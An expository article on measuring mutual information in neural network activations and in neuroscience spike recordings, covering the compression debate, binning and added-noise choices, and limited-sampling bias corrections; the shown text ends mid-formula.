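# Measuring mutual information in neural network activations, and the dispute over whether networks compress their inputs

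## What mutual information is, and why a network layer is a hard case

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals, on average, about another. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and is usually expressed in bits. Neuroscientists have used it since the 1950s to study how much a nerve cell's response reveals about a stimulus. Since at least the late 1980s, researchers have also used it to study how much the activity inside an artificial neural network reveals about the network's input, such as an image. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that this amount falls for most of training, and they considered this "compression" a large part of the explanation for why networks work. Other researchers soon disputed the finding, and much of the argument has been about the measurement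 rather than the networks.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy, H, is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone has looked at it. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die 2.585 bits. N equally likely values have log₂ N bits, the most that N values can have, and a variable that never changes has none. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

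Sayir (2014), in *3F1 Information Theory Course*, works through an example with two variables that is small enough to check by hand. The columns below can be read as three possible inputs X to a system, and the rows as three possible states of its activity T. Each cell holds the probability that the two occur together.

| | X = a | X = b | X = c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = α | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
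| T = β | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| T = γ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Without a look at T, the three inputs are almost equally likely, and H(X) is 1.5848 bits. Now suppose T turns out to be α. Input a then has a probability of 0.30/0.33, or about 0.91, and the uncertainty about X drops to 0.5230 bits. It drops to the same value for γ, and to 0.6402 bits for β. The average of these, with each row weighted by its total, is the conditional entropy H(X|T), 0.5628 bits. Mutual information is the size of the drop:

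I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = 1.5848 − 0.5628 = 1.0220 bits.

The information is called "mutual" because H(X) − H(X|T) equals H(T) − H(T|X). It is zero exactly when X and T are independent, and it never exceeds H(X).

### Two attractive properties, and what one of them costs

Renaming α, β and γ or shuffling the rows leaves the mutual information at 1.0220 bits, because it is invariant under any relabelling of X or T that can be undone. Merging rows can lose information. If an observer can no longer tell β from γ, the table shrinks to two rows and the mutual information falls to about 0.60 bits. By the data processing inequality, no processing of T alone can increase its information about X.

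Both properties suit a layered network, where each layer computes its activity from the layer before. Write T₁, T₂ and so on for successive layers and Y for the label that the network should predict (cat or dog, say). The inequality then gives two descending chains:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

Invariance means that researchers don't have to work out what each neuron does. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat a whole layer as one variable and describe it by two numbers, I(X;T) and I(T;Y), which lets them plot networks with quite different designs on the same chart.

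Because of this invariance, mutual information doesn't measure how usable the information is. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge that a random permutation of the input patterns leaves mutual information unchanged, so a simple rule and a very complicated one can get the same score. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, give an example of two networks with a single output each. In one, a threshold at 1/2 separates the two classes perfectly. In the other, the same threshold leaves an equal mix of classes on either side, and only a more complicated rule can separate them. Yet both outputs have the same mutual information with the input and with the label. Mutual information measures what an observer who could apply any decoding rule would learn from a layer, which may be far more than the next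 layer can use.

### What a layer is

A layer is a set of d neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activities in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed curve called the activation function. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The rectified linear unit, ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero and passes positive sums on unchanged, so it is flat only where its output is zero. A neuron is saturated when its activity is at a flat end of the curve, where even a large change in the sum barely changes the activity. The variable T is the list of all d activities.

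Training sets the weights, usually by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm takes a small random batch of examples, calculates a slight change to the weights that would reduce the error on that batch, makes the change, and repeats. One pass through the training examples is an epoch. To study information during training, researchers freeze the network at successive epochs and compute I(X;T) for each layer.

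Once its weights are frozen, an ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activity. A nerve cell's response varies from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, and this variation keeps the mutual information between stimulus and response at a sensible value. Without such variation, as in the network, the definition of mutual information gives a correct but nearly useless answer.

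### Why the answer is a constant or infinity

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a finite set of 4,096 equally likely input patterns, so H(X) is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits. If each pattern produces a different activity in the layer, T identifies the input exactly, so H(X|T) is zero and I(X;T) is 12 bits. As long as the activities stay distinct, I(X;T) is the same before and after training, whether they lie far apart or differ only in the sixth decimal place.

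With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, two inputs share an activity only through an exact coincidence among the weights, which has probability zero when the weights are drawn at random. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, point out that this holds even when a deeper layer has fewer neurons than the one before. The layer's information about the label then also stays fixed, at I(X;Y). With ReLU, two inputs that make every sum in a layer negative both produce all zeros there, and no later layer can separate them. Even so, as Amjad and Geiger observe, I(X;T) can change only when two inputs start or stop sharing an activity.

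This also applies to larger networks. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models, the kind behind current chatbots, almost surely give different prompts different internal states. Their proof assumes smooth activation functions and randomly drawn starting weights, and it covers any finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same internal state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to a model's output probabilities.

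These proofs treat activities as real numbers, but a computer stores them to a finite number of digits. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) puts single precision at roughly 2³² distinguishable levels per neuron. As long as that is fine enough to keep all the inputs distinct, I(X;T) stays at log₂ N for N equally likely inputs throughout training.

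If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information can be infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) applies the general definition to deep networks. This definition cuts the ranges of X and T into finitely many intervals, computes the information in the resulting table, like the one above, and takes the upper limit over all possible ways of cutting. If X is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a neuron copies it, cutting both ranges in half gives 1 bit, because the interval of T determines the interval of X. Cutting them into 1,024 equal intervals gives 10 bits, and a million gives about 20. The information grows without limit because the copy preserves all of X's infinitely many digits, so I(X;T) is infinite. It is also infinite if the neuron applies tanh instead of copying, because tanh is invertible and invertible functions don't change mutual information.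 Amjad and Geiger proved a general version of this result for tanh and several other functions, but with ReLU the information can be finite for some settings of the weights.

In the standard cases, the true mutual information is known in advance and does not depend on what the network has learned. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy write that "strictly speaking, there is nothing here to estimate" in the finite case.

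### Bins and noise

Published curves of I(X;T) do change, because the analyst has blurred the activity first. One way is binning, which divides each neuron's range into intervals and records only the interval. This merges activities, just as β and γ were merged in the table. For a deterministic network, the information is then the entropy of the binned activity, which can be computed by counting how many inputs land in each bin. The other way is to add random noise to the recorded activity and measure how much information about X remains. With two equally likely inputs, this is still 1 bit if their activities are far apart compared with the noise, but almost zero if they are close together.

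Both methods make the answer finite, but it then depends on a width that the analyst chose. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, gives an example with 512 data points in four equally common classes. The layer has two neurons, and its activations form four clusters, one per class. With the network unchanged, the result is 2 bits if each cluster falls into its own bin. Bins wider than the gaps between clusters put most of the points together, and the result is close to zero. Very narrow bins give nearly every point its own bin, and the result approaches log₂ 512, or 9 bits.

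Geiger adds that widening the bins has the same effect as shrinking the activities. Halving every activity in a layer leaves the true mutual information unchanged, because it is invariant to such rescaling, but may well lower the binned value. The binned value can also violate the data processing inequality. If large weights spread the activities out, two that share a bin in one layer can land in separate bins in the next, and the binned information then rises with depth. Saxe and colleagues note that the inequality does not apply to noise or bins that exist only in the analysis. The blurred quantity therefore lacks both of the properties that recommended mutual information. It still has some value as a geometric measure, since it reflects how many groups of inputs a layer keeps apart at a given resolution. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) reaches much the same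 conclusion about estimates of I(X;T) in deterministic networks.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, trained and ran networks in which every hidden neuron adds random noise to its own output. In these networks I(X;T) is finite without any adjustment by the analyst, the noise level is a property of the network, and the data processing inequality holds. A reported value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the noise was part of the network or added by the analyst only for the measurement.

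### Three sources of a reported number

A published estimate of mutual information depends on the network, the measurement assumption (the bin width or noise level the analyst chose), and estimation error. Estimation error is the difference between the true mutual information under that assumption and the value computed from finite samples.

The network's effect on binned information is easiest to see when the bins are fixed and no sampling is involved. Saxe and colleagues take a single tanh neuron with a bell-shaped distribution of inputs, divide its activity into 30 equal bins, and calculate the information exactly, varying only the neuron's one weight. As the weight grows from zero, the information first rises because the activities spread over more bins. It then falls towards 1 bit because the neuron saturates and nearly every input produces an activity in one of the two end bins.

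The measurement assumption can be examined by keeping the network fixed. Goldfeld and colleagues went back to the network with 4,096 inputs and varied only the bin size. With bins of 0.0001, all the hidden layers stayed at about 12 bits in almost every epoch. With wider bins, the values for the same training run changed over time. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen likewise found that different ways of binning lead to qualitatively different results, some supporting the compression claim and some contradicting it. Goldfeld and colleagues call such effects "estimation errors" because they treat the binned value as an inaccurate estimate of the true, constant value. It seems better to distinguish these effects from estimation error, because the calculation already covered every input and more data would not have helped.

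Estimation error in the strict sense does shrink with more data. Suppose we throw a die and toss a coin together four times. The two are independent, so their mutual information is zero. But if the die shows four different faces and the coin lands heads twice and tails twice, each observed face occurs with only one side of the coin. Treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities then gives 1 bit of mutual information. This is a plug-in estimate, and its tendency to be too high when there are few samples is called limited-sampling bias.

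A layer of many neurons has far more possible states than a die. The number of samples any good estimator needs for the entropy of a noisy layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons, d. For one of their noisy networks, where mutual information is well defined, Goldfeld and colleagues calculated that guaranteeing an error of at most about 0.8 nats (a little over 1 bit) would take 4 billion samples, though in practice the estimate stopped changing at about 4 million.

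## Limited samples and inflated information in neuroscience, 1955 to 2007

Neuroscientists faced limited-sampling bias long before anyone measured information in deep networks, because their experiments have few samples and many possible responses. To estimate how much a nerve cell's activity reveals about a stimulus, an experimenter presents each stimulus in a set repeatedly and records the response on every trial. Here X is the stimulus, T is the response and N is the total number of trials. Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, so T may be a count of spikes or a pattern of spike times.

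Recordings stay stable for a limited time, which limits the number of repetitions. Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2004), in *Entropy and information in neural spike trains*, analysed a visual nerve cell of a blowfly while a motor put the fly through the same ten seconds of motion 196 times, a large number by the standards of the field. The possible responses still far outnumber the repetitions. If an analyst divides 15 milliseconds into 30 slots and marks each slot as containing a spike or not, there are 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion. Most of them cannot occur, because a cell cannot fire again immediately after a spike, but tens of thousands remain. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, wrote that the error from limited sampling was occasionally as large as the information itself.

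### Why entropy comes out too low and information too high

The psychologist George Miller published the basic result in 1955. Suppose that a response can take R different values with true probabilities p₁ to p_R, and that an experimenter with N samples puts the observed frequencies in their place. Each frequency is right on average, but it fluctuates around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Each response contributes −p ln p to the entropy, and the graph of this function is an arch. On an arch, fluctuations to either side lower the average height. The loss is approximately half the curvature, 1/p, times the variance:

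½ × (1/p) × p(1 − p)/N = (1 − p)/(2N).

The probabilities of the R responses add up to 1, so their losses sum to (R − 1)/(2N) nats. The plug-in entropy is too low by about this amount because a small sample misses some possible responses and makes the cell look less variable than it is.

Information is a difference of two entropies, H(T) − H(T|X). All N trials go into the estimate of H(T). For H(T|X), the experimenter has to estimate a separate entropy for each stimulus, from that stimulus's trials alone. If stimulus s can produce R_s different responses and has N_s trials, its entropy comes out too low by (R_s − 1)/(2N_s) nats. Its weight in the average is N_s/N, so it contributes an error of (R_s − 1)/(2N). The errors of all the stimuli add up, and they usually make H(T|X) far too low while H(T) is only slightly too low. Since H(T|X) is the term with the minus sign, the information comes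 out too high:

bias of I(X;T) ≈ [Σ (R_s − 1) − (R − 1)] / (2N ln 2) bits,

where the sum runs over the stimuli and ln 2 converts nats to bits. In 1995 Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the bias as a series in powers of 1/N. When every one of S stimuli can produce every response, the leading term simplifies to (S − 1)(R − 1)/(2N ln 2). Panzeri and Treves extended it to stimuli that produce only some of the responses. They found little use for the later terms of the series, which are negligible while N is large and explode when N is very small.

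### Two neurons that carry nothing

Suppose an experiment presents 10 stimuli for 20 trials each, so that N is 200, and records a neuron with 16 possible responses that don't depend on the stimulus. The true information is zero, but the formula gives a bias of 9 × 15/(400 × 0.693), or about 0.49 bits. This slightly understates the bias, because if the 16 responses are equally likely, an exact calculation puts the average plug-in estimate at 0.58 bits.

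Two such neurons recorded together have 16 × 16 = 256 joint responses, and the formula gives a bias of about 8.3 bits. But the information about which of 10 stimuli appeared cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so the expansion is no longer accurate. For two neurons that carry no information about the stimulus, exact calculation gives an average plug-in estimate of 2.7 bits.

An analyst who compared these figures would also conclude that the two neurons together carry about 1.6 bits more than the sum of what they carry separately. Such errors affect partial information decomposition, which splits a pair's information into the redundant part that both neurons carry, the parts unique to each, and the synergy that only the two together provide. The bias of the synergy grows with the square of the number of possible responses per neuron, while the biases of the other parts grow linearly or more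 slowly. *Finite sampling bias correction for discrete partial information decomposition* (2025) derives approximate formulas for these biases and tests corrections on recordings from more than 53,000 pairs of neurons.

With still more neurons, every recorded response eventually differs from all the others. Each response then seems to identify its stimulus with certainty, so the plug-in estimate of the information equals the entropy of the stimulus. *Limitations to estimating mutual information in large neural populations* (2020) stresses that this happens whatever the true relation between stimulus and activity is.

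### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, compared five existing remedies for the bias. The Panzeri-Treves correction computes the leading term of the bias and subtracts it from the plug-in estimate. This term depends on R_s, the number of responses that stimulus s could produce, which is hard to determine. Using every bin for every stimulus overcorrects, because some stimuli never produce some responses. Counting only the bins that the recorded responses occupy undercorrects, because further trials would have filled more of them. Panzeri and Treves therefore estimate a number in between. They suppose that stimulus s can reach a certain number of bins, calculate how many of those bins would be occupied on average after N_s trials, and adjust the supposed number until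 the result matches the count in the data. This requires a rough assumption about the response probabilities, but the assumption affects only the correction.

They tested the method on simulated spike counts with 16 stimuli and 16 bins. Without the correction, it took about 256 trials per stimulus to reduce the bias to a few per cent of the information, but with it 16 were enough. They concluded that the method needs at least about as many trials per stimulus as there are bins. In the example above, 20 trials are therefore just about enough for one neuron with 16 responses, but a pair would need about 256 trials per stimulus.

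Experimenters can also reduce the estimation error by using fewer bins, but wide bins merge responses that may distinguish stimuli, and Panzeri and Treves saw no way to calculate from first principles how much information this loses. They suggested setting the number of bins roughly equal to the number of trials per stimulus. They also recommended at least as many trials per stimulus as there are stimuli, because with fewer bins than stimuli even a perfect code loses information. In their simulations, smoothing the responses with a bell-shaped curve before binning discarded more information than the sampling error had added.

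Golomb, Hertz and colleagues (1997), in *How Well Can We Estimate the Information Carried in Neuronal Responses*, tested the correction on simulated responses of two types of cell from the visual pathway to 32 black-and-white patterns. They used a million trials per pattern to obtain near-exact values for the information, then compared these with estimates from only 16 to 128 trials per pattern. The corrected estimates were accurate when a single number described each response. With three numbers per response, they were within 0.05 to 0.1 bits of the near-exact values, or about 10% of the total.

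The same study tested a small neural network that learned to guess the pattern from the response. Its outputs estimated the probability of each pattern given the response, and the study calculated the information from these probabilities. This method did about as well as the corrected bins, but its errors tend to have the opposite sign. A network that fails to learn some of the structure in the responses loses information, and Panzeri and Treves thought that this loss outweighed any upward bias. They cited earlier results in which a more detailed description of the responses appeared to carry less information than a less detailed one after passing through such a network. Extra detail cannot reduce the true information, because an observer could always ignore it.

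### Extrapolating to unlimited data

Quadratic extrapolation does not need a count of the possible responses. It assumes that the plug-in estimate from N trials is the true information plus a/N plus b/N², with unknown a and b. The analyst computes the estimate from all the trials, then from random halves, then from random quarters, and averages the results at each size. A parabola in 1/N through the three values, continued to 1/N = 0, gives the estimate for unlimited data:

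I ≈ (8/3) I(all) − 2 I(halves) + (1/3) I(quarters).

For the single neuron with 16 equally likely responses, the exact averages are 0.58, 1.08 and 1.68 bits. The formula turns these into about −0.04 bits, very close to the true value of zero. For the pair of neurons, the averages are 2.73, 3.00 and 3.15 bits, and the result is 2.3 bits. These averages are so near the maximum of 3.3 bits that they barely change with the number of trials, which leaves the parabola almost no trend to extrapolate. A plot of the estimate against sample size therefore looks reassuringly flat when the bias is at its worst.

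The assumed curve also has the wrong shape for small samples, because it goes to infinity as N approaches zero while real estimates level off. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* (2022) replaces a similar unbounded curve with a bounded one, which made the fits more accurate, especially for cells that fire rarely and for short recordings.

### Two kinds of shuffling

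Neuroscientists use the word "shuffling" for two procedures. The older one pairs stimuli and responses at random, which destroys any real information, and takes the remaining plug-in estimate as the bias. Subtracting this value often overcorrects. If each stimulus produces only a few of the possible responses, random pairing spreads all the responses over all the stimuli, which raises R_s for every stimulus and therefore raises the bias. Panzeri and Treves concluded that the subtraction is safe only when every stimulus can produce every response.

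The procedure that Panzeri and colleagues recommended applies to responses with several parts, such as the joint response of two neurons. For each stimulus separately, the analyst randomly reorders one neuron's trials relative to the other's. Each neuron keeps its own response frequencies, but any link between the two neurons on the same trial disappears. The information estimate is then

I_sh = H(T) − H_ind(T|X) + H_sh(T|X) − H(T|X).

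H_sh is the plug-in entropy of the reordered joint responses. H_ind is the entropy the pair would have if the neurons were independent at each stimulus, and it can be computed from each neuron's response frequencies separately. With unlimited data, H_sh equals H_ind, and I_sh equals the ordinary information. With few trials, H_sh and H(T|X) are both far too low by about the same amount, so their errors nearly cancel. The poorly sampled 256-response distributions for individual stimuli therefore affect the estimate much less, and 16-response distributions mostly replace them. For the two uninformative neurons, this alone reduces the average estimate from 2.7 bits to about 0.25.

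Panzeri and colleagues advised combining this estimator with one of the other corrections. In their tests, the combination was unbiased even with as few trials per stimulus as there were possible responses. Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009), in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP, EEG*, ran a similar comparison on a different signal, the slow voltage changes that an electrode picks up from many cells at once. They simulated the response of a monkey's visual cortex to 102 short film scenes and recorded the signal's strength at two frequencies, with six bins for each, giving 36 possible responses. The table shows roughly how many trials per scene each method needed for an accurate estimate.

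| Method | Trials per scene |
|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 3,600 or more |
| Panzeri-Treves or quadratic extrapolation | 128 |
| I_sh with either correction | 64 |
| I_sh with either correction, minus the remainder found by random pairing | 32 |

Random pairing again did badly as the only correction, because it greatly overestimated the bias of the plug-in estimate, but it worked well for removing the small error left after another correction. The two frequencies in this simulation varied almost independently. When the parts of a response are strongly correlated, the errors in I_sh cancel less exactly, and Magri and colleagues report that I_sh tends to be slightly too low.

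### Counting coincidences

All these corrections start from the plug-in estimate and assume that its error is moderate. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek proposed an estimator that does not start from the plug-in estimate and whose logic resembles the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 possible dates. Someone who did not know the length of the year could estimate it by asking people for their birthdays and counting the matches. The first matches appear when the number of people is near the square root of the number of dates. If all responses are equally likely, one can estimate the entropy from repeated responses in the same way, long before the sample includes every response.

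Real responses are not equally likely, so the estimator uses Bayesian statistics. It starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to each probability distribution that the responses might follow. A standard family of priors has one adjustable parameter, β. At β = 1 all distributions have equal weight, and as β approaches zero the result approaches the plug-in estimate. When there are many possible responses, however, each of these priors puts most of its weight on distributions with almost the same entropy, so choosing β nearly fixes the entropy estimate before any data are seen. The Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek prior mixes all values of β, weighted so that all entropy values are about equally probable in advance. The data then determine the estimate, and the calculation also gives an error bar.

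Nemenman and colleagues tested this on simulated spike patterns with the 30 slots described above and a true entropy of 13.57 bits. Extrapolating the plug-in estimate needed about 10,000 samples to recover the true entropy. The new estimator was correct within its error bars at about 100 samples, close to the square root of 2^13.57. In the fly recordings, its estimates matched those from extrapolation for short patterns, where extrapolation is reliable. For longer patterns, its estimates stayed stable as the number of samples grew, which is weaker evidence because there was no independent value to compare them with.

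The estimator works best when the true distribution is typical of its prior. If there are more rare responses than the prior implies, its estimate is too low, though never as low as the plug-in estimate. *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* (2023), a study of spikes that control movement, found that the estimator's information values kept rising as the analysts divided the responses more finely, so it also subtracted the value obtained from random pairing.

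### What no estimator can do

Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, examined the reliability of three common estimators: the plug-in estimate, the plug-in estimate with Miller's correction, and the jackknife. The jackknife recalculates the entropy with each sample left out in turn and uses the change to cancel the error. When the set of possible responses is fixed, all three estimators approach the true value as data accumulate. But experimenters with more data usually want finer bins. If the number of bins grows in proportion to the number of samples, each bin remains as poorly sampled as before, and the estimate can stay arbitrarily far from the true value even with unlimited data.

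Paninski also showed that the usual error bars are much too small in this situation. They measure only how much the estimate varies between repeated experiments, which is very little because replacing a single sample hardly changes it. A second experiment on the pair of neurons with an estimate of 2.7 bits would give nearly the same value. The error bars do not include the bias, which shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

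The fifth remedy in the 2007 comparison is Paninski's best universal bound. The plug-in formula adds a term −(n/N) ln(n/N) for each response that occurs n times in N samples. Other estimators can replace this term with other values chosen for each count n, including n = 0. The average of any such estimator is a polynomial in the true probabilities, so its bias depends on how closely a polynomial can follow the curve −p ln p. Paninski chose the values to keep the largest possible error over all distributions small, which gives the estimate a guaranteed limit on its error. The analyst must specify the number of possible responses in advance.

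Guarantees of this kind are called minimax results because they minimise the maximum error. In 2011 the computer scientists Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant showed that, to estimate the entropy of R possible responses to within a fixed small error whatever their probabilities, the best estimators need a number of samples proportional to R/log R. The plug-in estimate needs a number proportional to R. For a layer of d neurons that are each either on or off, R is 2^d, so the best estimators need fewer samples by a factor proportional to d, but each additional neuron still doubles R. This is consistent with the test in which Nemenman and colleagues' estimator succeeded with 100 samples, because the estimator worked on particular distributions and isn't guaranteed to work on all of them. Antos and Kontoyiannis proved in 2001 that if the number of possible responses is infinite, there is no fixed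 rate at which the error must shrink.

### The sign reverses in a deterministic network

With too few samples, estimates of a nerve cell's information in these experiments are too high because H(T|X) is so hard to sample. In a deterministic network with fixed bins, H(T|X) is exactly zero, so I(X;T) equals H(T) and the only sampling error is in H(T). Too few samples make the estimate of H(T) too low, and therefore also the estimate of I(X;T) for a deterministic layer.

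The plug-in estimate also has a ceiling at log₂ N, because N inputs can occupy at most N bins. With 10,000 test images, for example, the estimate cannot exceed 13.3 bits. If the layer's binned activity is spread evenly over 2²⁰ states, the true value for the whole population of images is 20 bits, and the estimate is still about 13.3. Suppose that training then reduces the true value from 20 bits to 16. The estimate falls by only about 0.1 bits, and the curve looks almost flat. (The network with 4,096 inputs escapes this problem because those inputs are the entire population.)

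The neuroscientists' corrections help only partly. Miller's correction, with R set to the number of occupied bins, adds at most half a nat, or 0.72 bits, which would raise 13.3 bits to about 14. Random pairing fails when each input appears only once. Each input still has one activity after any reordering, so the plug-in information is unchanged and subtracting it always gives zero. Counting coincidences, or pairs of images that share a state, is more useful. Ten thousand images form about 50 million pairs, and with 2²⁰ equally likely states, about 48 of those pairs would share a state. Dividing 50 million by 48 gives roughly a million states, or 20 bits. This calculation requires equally likely states, and it fails when there are so many states that no two images share one. For wide layers with continuous activities, researchers have turned to other estimators, which use distances between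 activities instead of counts.

The estimate of the layer's information about the label, I(T;Y), is still biased upwards, because inputs with the same label produce different activities and H(T|Y) is therefore not zero. The labels now correspond to the stimuli, and the examples of each label to the trials. If the same 10,000 images are divided equally among ten labels, and the 2²⁰ states are unrelated to the labels, the true value of I(T;Y) is zero. But almost every image has a state to itself, so the plug-in estimate is about 3.3 bits, the full entropy of the label. On a chart with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical, using too few inputs therefore shifts a layer's point left and up.

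## Bins, kernels, neighbours and added noise for continuous activity, 1981 to 2017

An experimenter can count spikes, but an artificial neuron's activity is a continuous number, so the analyst has to choose the resolution at which to measure it. The usual methods use bins, added noise or the distances between recorded activities. All of these methods predate the dispute over compression in deep networks, and most came from work on noisy data, where the true mutual information is finite.

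### Equal-width and equal-population bins

The simplest binning scheme gives every neuron b bins of equal width, so a layer of d neurons has b^d cells, one for each combination of bins. Tanh activity always lies between −1 and 1, and Saxe and colleagues divided that range into 30 bins. ReLU activity has no upper limit, so for ReLU networks they waited until training had finished, then divided the range between the smallest and largest activity of any neuron in any epoch into 100 bins. The bin width in the first epoch therefore depends on activity later in training. If a single neuron eventually reaches an activity of 50, and that is the maximum, every bin is 0.5 wide from the start.

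With 30 bins per neuron, a layer of ten neurons has about 6 × 10¹⁴ cells. If 10,000 inputs were scattered evenly over them, almost certainly no two would share a cell, and the estimate would equal its maximum of 13.3 bits. Real activities are much less scattered, because neurons are correlated and often saturated, so binning can still give lower values in small layers. In wide layers it usually can't, because two inputs share a cell only if they fall into the same bin in every neuron. If two images did so 90% of the time in each of 200 neurons, independently, the probability that they matched in all 200 would be below one in a billion.

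Equal-population bins each hold the same number of recorded activities, so they are narrow where activities are dense. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, considered adaptive bins of this general kind much better than fixed ones. But equal-population bins are uninformative for a single deterministic neuron. As long as the activities are distinct, b equally filled bins have an entropy of log₂ b, whatever the neuron computes. Stretching or squashing the activities doesn't change this, because the bin edges move with them. In a layer of d neurons, only the relation between neurons can change the entropy estimate, and there are still b^d cells.

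Saxe and colleagues tried a third placement of bin edges on the single tanh neuron described earlier, whose binned information had fallen towards 1 bit as its weight grew. They spaced the edges evenly along the neuron's weighted sum and passed them through tanh, which made the bins narrowest near −1 and 1, where the curve flattens. With these edges, the information kept rising with the weight.

### Noise as a limit on resolution

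The alternative to bins is to assume noise. In vision research, both ideas go back at least to Laughlin's *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (1981), which studied cells in the fly's eye that signal contrast with a graded voltage. Their response curve roughly follows the cumulative distribution of contrasts in natural scenes, so the response to a given contrast reflects the share of contrasts that are weaker, and all voltages are about equally common.

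*How does an organism extract relevant information from transcription factor concentrations?* explains why the fly's response curve is efficient. If voltages can be distinguished only down to a fixed step, and the cell's noise is smaller than that step, each contrast always gives the same voltage level. The information then equals H(T), as in a binned deterministic network, and is largest when all levels are equally likely. The fly's curve in effect turns equal-width voltage bins into equal-population contrast bins. The argument needs the fixed step because a noiseless continuous response would carry infinite information, a point for which Saxe and colleagues cite Laughlin. Whether the cell evolved to maximise information is in doubt. *Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) reanalysed Laughlin's data and found that minimising a certain reconstruction error explains the curve better.

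For a network layer, write h for the recorded activity and Z for random noise that does not depend on the input, and let T = h + Z. Once the input is known, the noise is all that remains uncertain, so H(T|X) = H(Z) and

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(Z).

Here H is the continuous version of entropy, −∫ p log₂ p, with a probability density in place of probabilities. Unlike ordinary entropy it can be negative, and it goes to minus infinity as the noise vanishes, which is how the information becomes infinite. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ in each neuron,

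H(Z) = (d/2) log₂(2πeσ²) bits.

Halving σ lowers the entropy of the added noise by d bits. If h varies smoothly in all d directions and the noise is already small, H(T) barely changes, so the reported mutual information for a ten-neuron layer rises by about 10 bits each time the analyst halves σ.

The same dependence can be calculated exactly for a linear neuron. If its input is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and its weight is w, then I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²). With σ = 1, a weight of 1 gives 0.5 bits and a weight of 10 gives 3.3 bits. Saxe and colleagues point out that the next layer can cancel this increase in weight by dividing its own weight by ten. The two networks then compute the same outputs, but I(X;T) differs between their hidden layers.

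The form and size of the noise in a nerve cell can be measured. *Adaptation and Selective Information Transmission in the Cricket Auditory Neuron AN2* assumes additive noise to derive the best response curve, then recalculates the information numerically with noise that depends on the firing rate. A deterministic network has no noise of its own, so any noise assumed for it cannot be checked against measurements.

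### Two inputs at a distance

Suppose two equally likely inputs produce activities a distance r apart, and the analyst adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only the noise along the line joining the two points can make them harder to tell apart, so the information depends on r/σ alone. The exact values below come from numerical integration, and the bounds on either side come from formulas explained in the next subsection.

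| Distance r/σ | Lower bound (bits) | Exact information (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Added noise makes the estimate change gradually, whereas in a binned calculation the same two points yield either 0 bits or 1 bit, depending on whether an edge falls between them. The two methods are otherwise closely related, and Geiger notes that the standard deviation of the noise plays a role similar to the bin size. However, they can blur activity by different amounts. Saxe and colleagues used a noise variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of 0.32. Rounding to one of 30 bins across the tanh range produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so their noise was about sixteen times coarser than their bins.

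The estimate also depends on the number of neurons, because distances between activity vectors grow as neurons are added. At σ = 0.32, a neuron whose activity is −0.1 for one input and 0.1 for the other carries about 0.07 bits. If 100 neurons all differ in this way, the two activity vectors are ten times as far apart and the layer carries almost the full bit. A noise level that makes most inputs indistinguishable in a narrow layer can therefore leave every input distinct in a wide one, and the estimate then stays at log₂ N throughout training, as it does with bins.

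### Bounds from pairwise distances

With many inputs, H(T) has no simple formula. One could simulate it by drawing noisy activities and averaging the negative logarithm of their density, but each draw requires a calculation for every input in the list. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, found bounds that need only the distances between activities. For N equally likely inputs with activities h₁ to h_N, the upper bound is

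I(X;T) ≤ −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ].

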